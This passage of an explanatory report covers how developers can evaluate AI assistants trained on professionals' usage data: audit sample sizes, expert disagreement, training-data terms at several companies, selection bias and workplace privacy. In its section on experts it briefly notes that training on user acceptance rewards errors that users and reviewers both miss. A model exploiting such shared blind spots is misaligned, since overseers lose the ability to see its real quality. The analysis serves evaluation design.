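The experts need to see rejected answers too, because judging only accepted ones can favour the wrong model. For example, lawyers might accept only half of a third version's answers. If 90% of the accepted answers and 40% of the rejected ones are good, this version beats A among accepted answers, but only 65% of its answers are good overall.

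How sure can the company be that B is worse? If experts judge *n* randomly chosen answers from each model, and *a* and *b* are the shares they judge good, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*)

| Answers judged per model | Estimated change in quality from A to B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.4 points | −18.7 to +5.9 |
| 200 | −6.4 points | −15.1 to +2.3 |
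| 400 | −6.4 points | −12.6 to −0.2 |
| 1,000 | −6.4 points | −10.3 to −2.5 |

With 200 answers per model, the company couldn't rule out that B was slightly better or conclude that it was safe to release. But with 10,000 logged answers per model, it could estimate the rise in acceptance to within about one point, so the less important number would look far more certain.

Even an audit of 400 answers per model would fail to detect a true fall of 6.4 points almost half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, experts would have to judge about 750 answers per model. At ten minutes each, the 1,500 answers across both models would take 250 hours and cost $50,000 at $200 an hour.

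A better choice of measure can reduce the cost. Bad answers that lawyers accepted rose from 12% to 22% of all answers with model B. With 200 answers judged per model, the interval for that increase is about 3 to 17 percentage points, which is enough to conclude that B is worse in this respect. The company should choose the measure before it sees the results, because someone who tries many measures will eventually find one that looks significant.

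These calculations treat every answer as independent. If the sample includes five answers given to each lawyer, and answers to the same lawyer tend to be similar in quality, the audit contains less information than its size suggests. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 400 answers provide about as much information as 286 independent ones.

### When the experts are wrong

The audit uses expert judgement as the correct answer, but experts disagree. In the studies of drug-interaction warnings, one team of reviewers judged 12% of overrides appropriate and another judged 68% appropriate. Two experts should therefore judge at least part of the sample separately, and the company should record their disagreements before they discuss them. A third specialist may be able to settle a dispute about which law applied. If the experts disagree about how cautious the advice should be, there may be no single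 right answer to train towards.

One specialist also can't cover every subject. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used two reviewers, one a specialist in code and mathematics. When checking 110 answers from the experiment with planted errors, the reviewers set aside 16 as too unfamiliar to judge. They also said they couldn't be certain the revised answers contained no new mistakes.

Random mistakes by reviewers make differences between models look smaller. If the experts approved 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, they would approve 73.2% of A's answers and 68.7% of B's. The measured gap would be 4.5 points instead of the true 6.4, and the company would need a larger sample to detect it.

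Shared blind spots are more dangerous, because training on acceptance rewards mistakes that lawyers don't notice, and the expert reviewers, who are also lawyers, may miss the same ones. If B's mistakes were subtler, so that the reviewers passed 40% of them instead of 20%, they would rate 74.8% of B's answers as good. B would then appear better than A, and judging more answers would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

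The developer can plant known errors in the sample and count how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, though real errors may be harder to spot. The developer can also use checks that don't depend on a reviewer's memory, such as searching a legal database for later decisions that cite a ruling, or running code on new inputs. These checks would catch some of the mistakes that a whole profession tends to make, but only the kinds that somebody thought to check for.

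### Whose work developers can train on

Companies that make AI assistants mostly exclude business customers' data from training by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* distinguishes between business and individual users for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic covers consumers in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* and commercial customers in *How do you use personal data in model training?* GitHub began using individuals' Copilot data for training on 24 April 2026. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* describes Privacy Mode, the setting that determines whether user data is used for training. Its *Privacy and data* adds that the setting is on by default for teams.

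| Company | What it may train on from individual accounts | What it may train on from business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chats and coding tasks, unless the user opts out | Nothing by default; organisations can opt in |
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it | Nothing, unless the customer joins its Development Partner Program, sends feedback or opts in |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Data from Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless the user opts out | Nothing from Business or Enterprise plans, or from repositories that enterprises own |
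| Cursor | Code, prompts and actions in the editor, if Privacy Mode is off | The same, but administrators can keep Privacy Mode on for everyone |

Cursor's terms may change. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Jungco, 2026) reports that SpaceX bought the company in August and that the product took the name Grok Build on 30 November.

Feedback buttons are an exception to these defaults. If someone who has opted out of training rates an answer in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may also use material that commercial customers send with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A lawyer who marks down a bad answer could therefore disclose facts about her client without meaning to. Anthropic keeps feedback, and chats that consumers allow it to train on, for five years, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

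These terms create a strong selection effect. Many professionals use individual accounts, and not everyone on a business account is an expert, but the excluded accounts probably contain a large share of the work done inside organisations. Employers' rules can exclude still more. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only through business licences that the university manages. Staff can't use a personal plan for that code unless they first turn training off and get written approval.

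Suppose 30% of lawyers' questions come from individual accounts, and the assistant answers 80% of them well. The other 70% come from business accounts and concern harder client matters, and it answers 60% of those well. A developer who can audit only the individual accounts would measure 80%, while the true figure is 66%. Giving more weight to the few difficult questions in the log can help if they resemble the missing ones. But no weighting can represent a kind of work that never appears in the log, just as no correction can recover clicks on a result that nobody saw.

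GitHub has trained on usage data from Microsoft's employees and reports that this raised acceptance rates for suggestions in several programming languages. Those employees are professionals doing real work, but their projects and habits may differ from those of programmers at a bank or a hospital. Acceptance is also only a proxy for how useful a suggestion is.

A developer could instead pay firms to contribute data under contract, or ask them to run the audit themselves and share only the totals. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would let a firm's data improve the model its own staff use. None of these arrangements would produce a random sample of professionals, because the firms that agree may do less sensitive work or have a better opinion of AI than those that decline.

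### Confidentiality and monitoring at work

Professionals' usage data often includes information that belongs to someone else. A lawyer can agree to share data about her own habits, but the facts in her questions belong to a client who expects her to keep them secret. Removing names may not be enough if the details of a transaction identify the company.

Stored training data can also leak. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, describes how an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that helped it train and run models. The attacker copied records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training. A few contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed, and the attacker used these to access other systems. The copied records came from fewer than 0.05% of users with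 Privacy Mode off. The prompts and code of users with Privacy Mode on were safe.

This makes steps 2 and 8 harder to justify without limits, since they require the developer to record more and keep it longer. The developer could keep full records only for the audit sample, remove passwords before storing anything, and delete the text once the experts have judged it. Cursor has since expanded its automatic scanning for exposed credentials.

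Employers can collect far more data than a software supplier can, and their staff may find it hard to refuse. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) describes weeks of opposition and a petition with more than 1,500 signatures. Meta then let employees pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. In June, it paused the programme after sensitive data became visible to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*).

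Monitoring may also change the behavior it records. An employee who thinks her manager will see the log might avoid asking basic questions, or leave a document open longer to look careful. An employer who wants useful data therefore has both practical and ethical reasons to ask employees for permission and keep the records out of performance reviews.
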